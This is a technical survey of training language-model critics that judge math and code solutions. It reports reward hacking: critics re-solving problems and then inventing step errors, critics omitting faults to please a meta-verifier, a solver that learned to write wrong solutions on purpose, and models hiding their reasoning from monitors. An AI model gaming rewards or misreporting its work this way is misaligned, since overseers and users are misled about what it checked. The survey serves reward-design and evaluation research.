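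When a critic can only accept or reject a step, its critiques soon agree often as it starts to favor one verdict. Four critiques of a step all agree 12.5% of the time if the critic is equally likely to accept or reject it. They all agree about 66% of the time if the critic gives one verdict with 90% probability, and about 96% of the time if that probability is 99%.

Agreement among the four verdicts does no harm if they are right. Nor does it by itself make a critic one-sided, because a confident critic can accept some steps and reject others. But when all four verdicts are wrong, training has no better critique to reinforce, and the critic keeps any bias it has already acquired. If a critic gives the same verdict 99% of the time, only about one group in 25 would contain a different one.

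Xiong and colleagues responded with clip-higher, a technique that changes the limit on how far a single update can move the model. The limit applies to the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. This ratio is commonly kept between 0.8 and 1.2, and a token beyond that range stops adding to the update. The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. Over many updates, familiar wording strengthens more easily than unusual wording, even if the unusual wording led to the right verdict.

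Clip-higher raises only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, so the rare token can rise to 1.28% in one update. The lower limit stays at 0.8, so training doesn't suppress unsuccessful outputs any faster. In an example run with the 7-billion-parameter critic, the change kept the outputs more varied and led to a higher training reward. Xiong and colleagues don't measure how removing it alone affects the ProcessBench score, as they do for other components, so its contribution to the final score is unknown. Pan and colleagues also set the upper limit to 1.28, to keep their model from settling into repetitive outputs.

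The technique works best as a precaution, because a higher limit has no effect once all four verdicts in a group agree. Sampling more critiques makes a dissenting verdict more likely. Yang, Guo and colleagues sample 16 for each solution. At that size, a critic that favors one verdict 90% of the time would give the same verdict throughout about 19% of groups, compared with 66% for groups of four. The larger groups require generating four times as much text.

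Clip-higher also doesn't correct an uneven training set. It can preserve some acceptances in a critic that mostly rejects, but if 80% of the solutions are wrong, the rewards will still favor rejection. Xiong and colleagues used both balancing and clip-higher, which address different causes of a critic giving nearly every solution the same verdict.

### Balancing verdicts within each problem

Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions prevents a critic from gaining an advantage by always giving the same verdict, but the critic can still learn the shortcut of accepting solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. It would then give both verdicts equally often without reading any of the solutions.

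In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) sampled 16 solutions to each competition problem and, to prevent this, removed from the training data every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A critic never sees both a good and a bad solution to such a problem, so it can learn which problems are easy but nothing about how good and bad solutions differ.

Their critic's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. A critic trained without the filter did worse, and the gap grew as training continued. They used the same problems to choose the best version of the critic, which may have slightly inflated the 94.5%, but its accuracy on the 2025 problems was also high. The critic's mistakes did not necessarily follow problem difficulty. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, the critic misjudged 17 of 64 solutions. This suggests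 that the critic did more than estimate each problem's difficulty, but doesn't show that it checked the steps.

The filter doesn't equalize the numbers of right and wrong solutions. For example, it keeps all 16 solutions to a problem with one right solution and 15 wrong ones. To see what the different kinds of filtering accomplish, suppose a training set has three problems with ten solutions each. Problem A has ten right solutions, B has three, and C has none. The table gives the accuracy of a critic that rejects every solution and of one that accepts every solution to A and rejects the rest.

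| Training data | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Rejects everything | Judges by problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 13 | 17 | 57% | 90% |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong overall | 13 | 13 | 50% | 88% |
| Only problems with both kinds | 3 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| One right and one wrong for each such problem | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Reducing the larger class removes the reward for a fixed verdict but hardly affects the critic that judges by problem. Weighting the rewards has the same result because it also corrects only the class totals. Dropping problems A and C limits what the critic can gain from judging by difficulty, but in this example it increases the reward for a fixed verdict. Choosing one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, as Yang, Wang and colleagues do, makes both shortcuts no better than a coin flip.

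Removing problems that have only right or only wrong solutions is not enough. Xiong and colleagues did this before labeling any steps, and their critic still became one-sided when they left out the balancing.

Filtering in pairs discards the most data. If each of five solutions to a problem has a 10% chance of being correct, about 59% of problems (0.9⁵) would have no correct solution and would drop out. At 45%, about 7% would drop out because their solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Both figures would be higher in practice, because some problems are much harder than others. The losses fall mainly on the hardest problems, so the critic gets little practice on the problems where solvers most need help. Researchers could sample more solutions to those problems until a correct one appears, but this can take many attempts.

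Reducing the larger class also discards labels, which is a problem when they are expensive. With 56.5% positive labels, equalizing the classes discards 13% of the steps. Under the simplest labeling rule, 70.2% of the labels from the smaller solver were positive, so balancing would discard about 40%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that balancing changed the data enough to lower the critic's accuracy on ordinary, unbalanced steps. Weighting keeps every example but gives a few of them a lot of weight. If ten solutions in a batch of 100 are right, those ten determine half of the total reward, and mislabeling one of them has as much effect as mislabeling nine of the wrong solutions.

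All these methods assume that the solver is trying to get the answer right. When Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for critiques of its own new solutions, it learned to write wrong solutions on purpose.

### Shifting the balance through the reward

Sometimes a critic should lean toward one verdict. For example, if a person will rely on every solution that the critic accepts, a false acceptance may be much worse than a false rejection. Yang, Wang and colleagues show that small differences in reward can make a critic lean toward one verdict. They gave a reward of 0.6 for accepting a correct solution and 0.8 for rejecting an incorrect one, instead of 0.7 for both.

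The effect follows from which verdict has the higher expected reward. If the critic assigns a solution a probability c of being right, the expected reward is 0.6c for accepting and 0.8(1 − c) for rejecting. Accepting is better only if c is above 0.8/1.4, or about 57%. With the two rewards swapped, the threshold falls to about 43%.

As expected, when rejection earned the higher reward, a larger share of the solutions the critic accepted were right, but it accepted fewer of the right solutions. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect. On balanced data, rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 create the same incentive as equal rewards on data with 43% right solutions, which is close to the 45% that the team measured late in training. Even a modest surplus of wrong solutions can therefore have much the same effect as deliberately rewarding rejection more.

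*Locating Hidden Failures* uses a product reward to guard against a fixed verdict from critics that label many steps in one critique. Averaging a critic's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps would give 0.5 to a critic that labels every step "correct". Most steps in an agent's run are correct, so even a critic with some skill may struggle to score higher. Requiring every label to be right would be too strict, because one mistake in a long run would reduce the reward to zero.

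Multiplying a critic's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps gives partial credit without rewarding a critic that gives every step the same label. Suppose a failed run has 20 steps, of which two are wrong. A critic that labels all 20 correct gets 90% of the labels right but scores zero. A critic that finds both wrong steps and wrongly flags three correct ones scores 15/18 × 1, or about 0.83.

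A critic that labels each step by flipping a coin would earn an average product of 0.25, more than any constant labeling would earn. The reward favors variety even before the critic has any skill. This may be useful early in training, but it means a critic can give mixed verdicts without checking anything.

*Locating Hidden Failures* reports that its trained critic avoided the strong leaning toward one verdict seen in the larger models tested. The critic had also learned from accurate written examples before reinforcement learning, so the product reward may not be the only reason. The method should also work for mathematical critics that label every step of a solution. It doesn't suit a critic that gives a whole solution a single verdict, because one label cannot show how well the critic handles both classes.

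The product also does not correct for the mix of runs. When an agent has made no mistakes, there are no wrong steps to find, so in the paper the critic instead earns the full step score by labeling every step correct. A critic that always labeled every step correct would earn 0 on failed runs and the maximum of 1 on runs without mistakes. If 60% of the training runs had no mistakes, it would average 0.6, so the researchers would still have to balance the two kinds of run.

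## Getting critics to check the steps instead of solving the problem again

If a critic trains on one right and one wrong solution to every problem, it gains nothing from always giving the same verdict or from judging problems by their difficulty. It can still earn the reward by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. Once it has worked out that the answer to 3(x − 2) = x + 8 is 7, it can reject the example solution, which gives 1, from the last line alone. This comparison shows that the solution is wrong but not that the error is in step 2, so anything the critic writes about the steps is guesswork.

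Language models are usually trained much more on solving problems than on criticizing solutions, so re-solving is an easy method for a critic to start with. The critic then only has to compare its final answer with the solution's, however many steps the solution has. When the label records only whether the final answer is right, this comparison tests exactly that.

### How accurate re-solving is

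Let s be the chance that the critic solves the problem. Let c be the chance that, when it fails, its wrong answer matches the solution's wrong answer. A critic that accepts a solution only when the two final answers match then has

P1 = s

P2 = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

A critic that solves the problem again accepts a right solution only if it also gets the right answer, and it rejects a wrong solution if it gets the right answer or a different wrong one. The formula applies to problems of similar difficulty, because s is usually lower on the problems that solvers get wrong. The table shows the results when half of the solutions are right.

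| s | c | P1 | P2 | Right verdicts | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 94.5% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 52% | 53% |

Solving the problem again and comparing answers is hard to improve on when the critic can solve 90% of the problems. When it can solve only 40%, it rejects most of the correct solutions, though it still catches 94% of the wrong ones because its own wrong answers usually differ from theirs. Its critiques also get worse, because when it rejects a correct solution, it has no real error to report.

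In the last row, the critic and the solver tend to make the same mistakes. If both subtract 6 from 8 in the example, both get 1, and the critic accepts the solution. Shared mistakes are most likely when a model judges its own work or that of a closely related model. At c = 0.6, the accepted solutions are hardly more reliable than the full set.

Outcome labels can even make re-solving earn more reward than perfect checking. Half of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer, but 521 of those contain a wrong step. A critic that checked every step perfectly would reject those 521, which outcome labels mark as correct, so it would earn the reward on only 84.7% of solutions. With c = 0.1, a re-solver would do better if it solved more than about 72% of the problems. If 51.8% of right answers came with a wrong step, as on Omni-MATH, that threshold would fall to about 53%.

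Other evidence suggests that solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning are common on competition problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students review solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with outcome rewards. Of 117 solutions with the right answer, only 49.6% had sound reasoning. None of the 13 solutions with right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

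### What untrained critics do

Researchers have seen re-solving in models instructed, but not trained, to act as critics. *S²R* (2025), which teaches models to check and correct their own work, reports that existing models tend to verify a solution by solving the problem again and comparing answers. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes tried to solve the problem themselves and then failed to give a verdict in the required form. They suspect the habit comes from the models' earlier training. They don't report how often the models re-solved problems, and they also attribute missing verdicts to endless repetition and overlong reasoning.

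Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this on a larger scale, using 15 models as both solvers and critics. The critics accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, as the formula predicts. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues sampled correct solutions that GPT-4o had judged. They had GPT-4.1-mini check whether GPT-4o had done any solving of its own in its critiques and, if so, whether that work contained mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a solution contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solving.

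That percentage probably overstates how often false rejections came from mistakes made while solving the whole problem again. GPT-4.1-mini was told to count even a partial or implicit solution, including any statement about what the correct reasoning would be. A critic that redid step 2 of the example and made an arithmetic error would count, even though it was checking the step. In the other 60.9% of false rejections, GPT-4.1-mini found no mistake of this kind.

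Gupta and Joshi's survey cites two results from the same paper that come from different critics, though the survey's wording suggests a single one. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver.

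The false rejections fit re-solving well, but the fall in rejection accuracy does not. In the formula, P2 cannot be lower than s, because a critic that solves the problem always rejects a wrong answer. A pure re-solver could therefore reject as few as 17% of wrong solutions only if it solved at most 17% of the problems. The problems in this comparison were harder than average, because every solver had failed each of them at least once. But Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of problems on which the 15 models averaged 20% to 30%, so its success rate in this comparison was probably well above 17%.

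Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation. Strong solvers make fewer obvious slips, and their early mistakes lead to orderly solutions that look correct. A critic that follows such a solution step by step can accept the bad assumption behind it, while one that solved the problem independently might not.

Other results in the paper suggest that the critics did not rely on re-solving alone. P1 and P2 are both at least s, so a critic that only re-solves problems should judge solutions at least as accurately as it solves problems. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium-difficulty problems, but its average accuracy as a critic on them was only about 75%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their accuracy as critics differed by about ten percentage points. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because a model may solve problems less carefully when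 it is writing a critique.

Reasoning models fit the formula more closely than ordinary models do. The formula predicts that both P1 and P2 rise as problems become easier. Zhou and colleagues found that both rose for two reasoning models, but only P1 rose for ordinary models. Better step checking could also explain why both rose, since the steps of easy problems are easier to check.

Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the solution in one experiment, and to grade the solution step by step in another. In both experiments, acceptance accuracy was higher on easier problems and rejection accuracy was lower with stronger solvers, so we can't use these trends to determine which method a critic is using.

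Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the role of shared mistakes more directly. They evaluated 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. Models that solved problems better were generally more accurate critics, but they also wrongly accepted more answers when the solver was the same model or from the same family. When the solver came from another family, stronger models wrongly accepted slightly fewer answers.

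Lu and colleagues also measured the gain from having a solver retry until a critic accepts its answer, defined as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. The gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when the solver and critic came from different model families, and it fell as their answers became more alike. This follows from the formula if similar models have a higher c. In the table above, raising c from 0.1 to 0.6 at s = 0.4 cuts the gain from 37 percentage points to 3.

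Besides shared mistakes, another possible reason that models gain little from judging themselves is that some already check their work while solving, so a second check adds less. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

### Whether training teaches critics to re-solve

All of these results come from critics without verdict-only training. They show that models may re-solve problems even without it, but not that the reward creates or strengthens the habit. None of these studies counted how often a critic re-solved problems before and after such training.

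Some training results are consistent with critics re-solving the problem but don't show that they do. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on critiques, and it became better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), which rewards only the verdict, states a similar result in its title. The models could have improved by practicing re-solving, or by learning algebra from checking steps.

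Heimdall, the critic that Shi and Jin trained on competition problems, offers better evidence because its reward depended only on the verdict and they examined some of its critiques. Several features of its training encouraged re-solving. Its instructions were to judge whether "the final answer in the solution is correct", and the labels came from comparing final answers. The critic also received only the summary at the end of the solver's work, which sometimes reached the answer in a single sentence. A critic with so little to check often has to work out the answer itself.

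Even so, Shi and Jin identify two kinds of real checks in the critiques they describe. In forward checking, the critic tests whether each step follows. In backward checking, it tests whether a result satisfies the conditions of the problem. In the equation example, backward checking would substitute x = 1, which gives −3 on the left and 9 on the right. This proves that the answer is wrong without solving the equation, but it doesn't find the slip in step 2 either.

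For each of four problems in a 2025 competition, the solver produced only one right solution in 256 attempts. Heimdall picked out the right solution to one of them, and its critique went through the solution's formula for a sequence and recalculated early terms. This is hard to explain by re-solving, because a critic no better than the solver at that problem would have had about a 1 in 256 chance of getting the answer itself. Heimdall failed to identify the right solutions to the other three problems, which involved spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model it started from.

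Shi and Jin also had experts review Heimdall's verdicts on ten proofs from mathematical olympiads. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight faulty ones. One critique accepted a proof's conclusion as true but marked its fourth step as wrong. Comparing answers would miss this kind of error. The test is too small to prove much, and a critic that rejected all ten proofs would have been right eight times. The instructions for proofs also asked whether each step was correct, so the critic may have behaved differently on ordinary problems.

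Heimdall shows that a critic trained only on verdicts can check steps at least sometimes. Shi and Jin don't report how often it solved the problem again instead, or whether training changed that. Guo and colleagues object to training Heimdall on outcomes because so many correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust the labels, but they didn't test whether Heimdall accepted such solutions.

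### Tests that can detect re-solving

The most informative tests change a solution so that re-solving the problem and checking the steps lead to different verdicts. Suppose a solution correctly reaches 2x = 14, wrongly claims that x must be even, and then divides to get x = 7. A critic that only re-solves the problem would accept this solution because the final answer is right, but a critic that carefully checks each step would reject it.

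A critic may miss an error because it is bad at checking, not because it solved the problem again. A fair test therefore also needs a second version of the solution, with the same false claim but a wrong final answer. If the critic reports the false claim much more often in that version, its critique depends on the final answer.

| Test | What a pure re-solver would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
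| Separate problems the critic can and cannot solve | Accept right solutions only to problems it can solve | Run on untrained critics |
| Remove the final answer | Lose the answer it needs for comparison | Not run in these studies |
| Change only the final answer | Change its verdict, and accept a faulty solution if the new answer is right | Not run in these studies |
| Put a wrong step before a right answer | Accept the solution | Natural examples exist, but these studies don't compare matched pairs |
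| Read the critique | Write out its own solution, if it shows its work | Zhou and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues, and a few cases by Shi and Jin |

For the first test, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself. Researchers could easily apply the same split to a trained critic by having it solve each problem many times, then comparing its P1 on the problems it usually solves with its P1 on those it usually fails. A critic that only re-solves problems should have a P1 close to its solving rate on every group of problems. A gap between the two groups would not by itself prove re-solving, since understanding a problem also helps with checking.

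Removing the last line may not be enough to hide the answer. Even if the example stopped at 2x = 2, a critic could divide by 2 and compare the result with its own answer. In a longer solution, researchers would have to remove enough steps to make finishing it difficult. They should also compare the critic's verdicts with human labels for the remaining steps, because removing the end of a solution can remove its only error.

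Changing only the final answer is easy, but it is more useful to change a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. If the last line of a sound solution changes from 7 to 5, a critic should reject it whether it checks the steps or solves the problem again. Changing the last line of the faulty solution from 1 to 7 leaves the slip in step 2 in place, and the last line no longer follows from the step before it, so a critic that accepts the solution has almost certainly relied on the answer.

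ProcessBench already contains 521 solutions with a wrong step before a right answer, which could be used for this test. A researcher could report a critic's accuracy on them separately from its accuracy on solutions with wrong answers. The solutions aren't matched pairs, and errors that don't affect the answer may be harder to notice, but a very large gap between the two accuracies would still be a warning sign.

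Reading critiques is the most direct test, but a critic does not have to write down everything it does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A critic could therefore solve the problem silently and then write plausible comments on each step. The small critics in most of these experiments may be less able to do this, but simple equations require little hidden work. Penalizing critiques that contain a full solution could also teach a critic to leave the solution out and keep using it. Tests that alter the solution don't depend on what the critic writes down.

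### Hiding the rest of the solution

One way to discourage re-solving is to hide the final answer from the critic. Xiong and colleagues' critic receives only the problem, the earlier steps and one new step. At step 2 of the example, it would receive 3x − 6 = x + 8 followed by 2x = 2, and the natural check is whether the second equation follows from the first.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies the same arrangement mathematically. Its critic checks each step in turn, answering yes if the step is valid assuming the earlier steps are correct. The theory assumes that the problem and the preceding steps contain enough information to judge each step. This holds for most algebra, but it is less clear for a proof that omits a case, where the only error may be the claim that the proof is complete.

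Hiding later steps makes re-solving less convenient but does not prevent it. The critic can still solve the whole problem and check the new step against its answer. For example, if its answer is x = 7 and the step says 2x = 2, substituting 7 shows that something has gone wrong. This works less well for steps that define a quantity or choose a method, because they contain no claim that the final answer can contradict. The last step usually contains the answer, so the critic can still compare answers there.

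Guo and colleagues' system shows a model the entire solution, including the answer, and asks separately whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The system rejects the solution if any step fails. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the critic, this raised the score for identifying flawed solutions from 75.89% to 83.39%.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for flawed solutions. When most solutions are flawed, a critic can score well by rejecting all of them. On the dataset's 146 problems that ask for an answer, this would score about 75%. The improvement suggests that attending to each step separately helps, but the experiment did not test whether the original critic had been re-solving the problems.

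### Using labels that depend on the steps

Asking a critic for the first wrong step reduces the reward it can get by re-solving the problem. Suppose solutions have nine steps and half of them contain no errors. A re-solver gets the right answer 90% of the time (s = 0.9), and when it is wrong, its answer matches a faulty solution's 10% of the time (c = 0.1). If it only has to judge each solution correct or incorrect, it earns the reward 94.5% of the time. If it must name the first wrong step and picks one at random whenever the answers differ, it is right on 90% of the error-free solutions but only 11% of the faulty ones, for an average of 50.5%. A critic that checks the steps and is right on 75% of both kinds would then earn more than the re-solver.

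A critic that solves the problem again can locate an error better than by random guessing if it compares its own working with the solution line by line. If its second line is 2x = 14 and the solution's is 2x = 2, it has found the error. This is close to a genuine check, but it fails when the solution uses a different valid method, because the critic may report the first difference as an error.

*DeepCritic* trains its critic on labels for the first wrong step, but the value of such labels depends on where they come from. Its rollout rule normally misses wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which a human annotator could mark. The rule requires every completion from the wrong step onward to fail, and completions from the last step of such a solution will normally succeed. Step labels may also not be necessary for learning to locate errors, since RefCritic, a critic trained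 partly on whether its critiques lead to better revisions, learned to do so without them.

Other rollout rules have the same weakness. In the solution that wrongly claims x is even because 2x = 14, almost every completion from that claim would still reach 7, so the rollout label would be "correct" and a critic that pointed out the false claim would lose the reward. Rollout labels give the critic more information about where a solution went wrong than a single outcome label does, but they still measure the chance of reaching the right answer.

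Khalifa and colleagues instead used human step labels to filter training data. They collected 1,000 critiques from QwQ-32B-Preview, keeping only those that were short enough, had the right format and agreed with the human label for every step. They then trained several models to imitate these critiques, without reinforcement learning. A critique that compares final answers and guesses about the steps would seldom pass the filter, though Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some unsound critiques may remain.

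The trained critics did much better on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model gaining more than 70 points. Critiques without a readable verdict became less common in every model except QwQ-32B-Preview, where they increased slightly. Much of the gain could therefore come from critics finishing their critiques and using the right format. The researchers did not repeat their measurement of re-solving after training, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter stopped critics from solving the problem again.

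### Step labels compared with outcome labels

The comparison that seems to favor step labels most strongly is between the critic of Xiong and colleagues and RL Tango, an earlier critic by Zha and colleagues (2025). RL Tango also comments on individual steps, but its reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer. Zha and colleagues assumed that the critic would have to judge the steps to judge the final answer accurately. Both critics started as 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. On ProcessBench, RL Tango averaged 43.9 and the critic trained on step labels averaged 61.9.

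Xiong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that step labels provide a better training signal. But their own results show that other choices can change the score by similar amounts, even when every version uses step labels. With the simplest rule for turning rollouts into labels, their critic scored 53.8, so the choice of rule accounts for 8.1 of the 18 points. Leaving out balancing cut another version's score to 47.9, only four points above RL Tango.

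Xiong and colleagues also divided solutions into more coherent steps and showed the critic one new step at a time. Either choice could have contributed to the higher score, and the comparison does not measure how often either critic re-solved problems.

A clean test would train two critics from the same starting model on the same solutions, with the same balancing and amount of computation, so that only the labels differ. Researchers could then give both critics solutions with wrong steps but right answers. If the critic trained on outcomes missed many more of those errors but did as well as the other critic on solutions with wrong answers, it would likely be because it was solving the problem again. A difference in the overall ProcessBench score alone could simply mean that one critic had received more information about where errors occur.

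### Instructions and proof problems

The easiest remedy is to tell the critic not to solve the problem again. *S²R* asked existing models to "verify the correctness of the answer without re-solving the problem" and used another model to filter out invalid responses. It then used the remaining examples to train its own model to examine a solution from a different perspective. The filter matters because a model can ignore the instruction, or solve the problem again without showing it in what it writes.

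*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed instruction to one of its untrained baseline critics. The critic is to inspect the given solution and not re-solve the problem, except for a single small derivation where necessary. Suggested checks include whether algebraic steps are legal, substituting proposed answers and looking for missed cases. The exception is sensible because checking many steps requires redoing a calculation.

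Their trained critic is instead told to start by listing what needs checking, without calculating anything or deciding whether the solution is right. It then works through the list, with access to a Python interpreter, and ends with its verdict. A forward version starts from the problem, and a backward version starts from the conclusion. Both learn from a reward that depends only on the verdict, so training does not penalize a critic for using the interpreter to solve the whole problem.

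The trained 4-billion-parameter critic was better than the untrained models at choosing among 128 solutions. It chose correctly on 79.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.4% for an untrained reasoning model of the same size. But the two critics differed in training, instructions and access to tools, so the result provides little evidence about whether separating planning from checking reduces re-solving. It provides no evidence about the effect of the instruction not to re-solve, which only the baseline received.

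Proof problems rule out the simplest form of re-solving, in which the critic works out its own answer and compares it with the one given, because the question already states the conclusion. A critic judging a proof that there are infinitely many primes learns nothing by checking that the proof ends with that statement. Shao, Luo and colleagues train their critic on proofs scored by experts. However, expert scores are expensive, and a critic could still write its own proof and mark down any other approach.

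### When re-solving is a good check

Solving part of a problem independently is often the best way to check a step. The good critique in the example does this when it works out that step 2 should give 2x = 14. This differs from solving the problem again because the critique starts from the solver's previous line and compares its result with the solver's next line, so the verdict depends on the solver's reasoning.

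Solving the whole problem can also protect a critic from a persuasive mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that a flawed solution easily misleads critics that read it. A critic that had first worked out its own answer would have a reason to look again. Qwen2.5-72B's rejection accuracy fell to 17%, which shows how serious the problem can be. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.1, a re-solver would reject 94% of wrong solutions, although a weaker model may well share more of a strong solver's mistakes than that value of c implies.

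Re-solving is especially defensible when the critic only has to choose among final answers. If c is low and half of all solutions are correct, 87% of the solutions the critic accepts are correct, even with s = 0.4. Rejecting most of the correct solutions may be acceptable in a system that can generate many. The same critic would be much less useful to a student or a solver that needed to know which step to fix.

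Solving the problem again also gives up one of the main advantages of checking, which is that it can be much easier than finding a solution. For example, multiplying two large primes to confirm a factorization takes far less work than finding the factors. A critic that only re-solves can recognize a right solution only if it could have produced the answer itself, so it can't help with problems that only a stronger solver can solve.

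## Checking that the errors a critic reports exist

A critic that discovers a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself still has to write a critique, so it has to blame some step. For the example solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 8, it might write:

> Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 divides both sides by 2, which requires x to be nonzero, and the solution never checks this. The first wrong step is therefore step 3, and the solution is incorrect.

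The solution is incorrect, so this critique earns the full reward if the reward depends only on a correct/incorrect verdict. But its objection is false, because the condition applies to dividing by x, not by 2. The critique also approves step 2, which contains the real mistake.

A solver that acted on this critique would add a check for x = 0 and arrive at x = 1 again. A student might learn a rule that doesn't exist. A reader who saw that step 3 is fine might dismiss the verdict too and keep the wrong answer. The single word "incorrect" would have been more useful, because it would not have steered anyone away from the error in step 2.

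OpenAI ran into this problem with critics of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug and rate several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward for training a critic, CriticGPT. Because the raters had read the critiques, this reward depended on more than the verdict. CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary or trivial bugs than ChatGPT, but its rate was "still quite high", and the paper warns that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

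McAleese and colleagues also found that models that invented more bugs caught more real ones, since a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. They could adjust the balance between real and invented bugs by scoring 28 candidate critiques, with a larger or smaller bonus for each passage criticized, and choosing among them, but they did not know which balance was best. A reward that discourages invented errors therefore also has to keep the critic from just reporting less. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

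### DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, uses a second model to check whether the faults a critic reports exist. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a critic to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score.

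The first version of the reward was a format reward multiplied by a score reward. The format reward is 1 if the output contains a critique and a score in the required wording, and 0 otherwise. The score reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s is the experts' score. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 receives 0.5, so a critic that gave every proof 0.5 would always receive at least half the maximum reward.

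Neither part depends on whether the reported faults exist. The loophole mainly concerns flawed proofs, because a critic that invents a fault in a sound proof will usually lower its score and lose reward. In a flawed proof, an invented fault supports the right score just as well as a real one. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in four steps:

1. Train a first critic with the format and score rewards.
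2. Have experts rate the quality of its critiques 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. Train a meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to predict these ratings from the problem, the proof and the critique.
4. Train the critic further with the reward format × score × meta, where "meta" is the meta-verifier's rating.

The rating depends mostly on whether the faults that the critique names are valid. It is 0 if none are valid, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are. A critique whose faults are all valid still gets 0.5 if it contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't match its findings. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must ignore praise. It must also treat a critique that finds no faults as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors.

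The table shows the rewards for different critiques under these rules. The critic gives the right score in the first three rows and a score of 1 in the last.

| Critique | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward if the proof is worth 0 | Reward if the proof is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only real faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real fault and an invented one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only invented faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |
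| Names no faults | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the meta-verifier, the first three critiques would all earn 1. With it, a critic no longer gains by inventing a fault, but it can gain by overlooking one. On a proof with a minor error, a critique that reports no errors earns 0.5, as much as one that identifies the error and adds an imaginary one. Only the score reward penalizes missed faults, so a critic that has some evidence of a small error but can't locate it maximizes its reward by reporting none.

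On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. Each critique is rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that between 15% and 30% of critiques had some defect, and an average of 0.96 means that between 4% and 8% did.

The meta-verifier produced both averages, and the critic had trained to earn high ratings from it. Some of the increase could therefore come from faults that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. The critic could also have learned to leave out doubtful faults, which would raise its rating without making it better at finding errors. Expert ratings of critiques from before and after this training would show how much of the gain is real, but the paper does not report this comparison. It also does not isolate the effect of the new reward, because the improved critic had trained on rating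 critiques too, with the experts' ratings as labels.

### Labeling proofs automatically

Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to replace the experts who scored proofs. As their solver improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. They first gave the experts several critiques of each proof as a guide, then noticed that the meta-verifier was designed to judge such critiques.

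The automatic procedure starts with n independent critiques of a proof. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments, and the critique counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof receives 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

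Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and that five critiques give a proof a score of 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If at least three of the five assessments confirm each of the two critiques that gave 0, the proof is labeled 0, even though most critiques found nothing wrong. If the assessments reject all three critiques that reported errors, the proof is labeled 1. If they confirm only the critique that gave 0.5, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the dataset.

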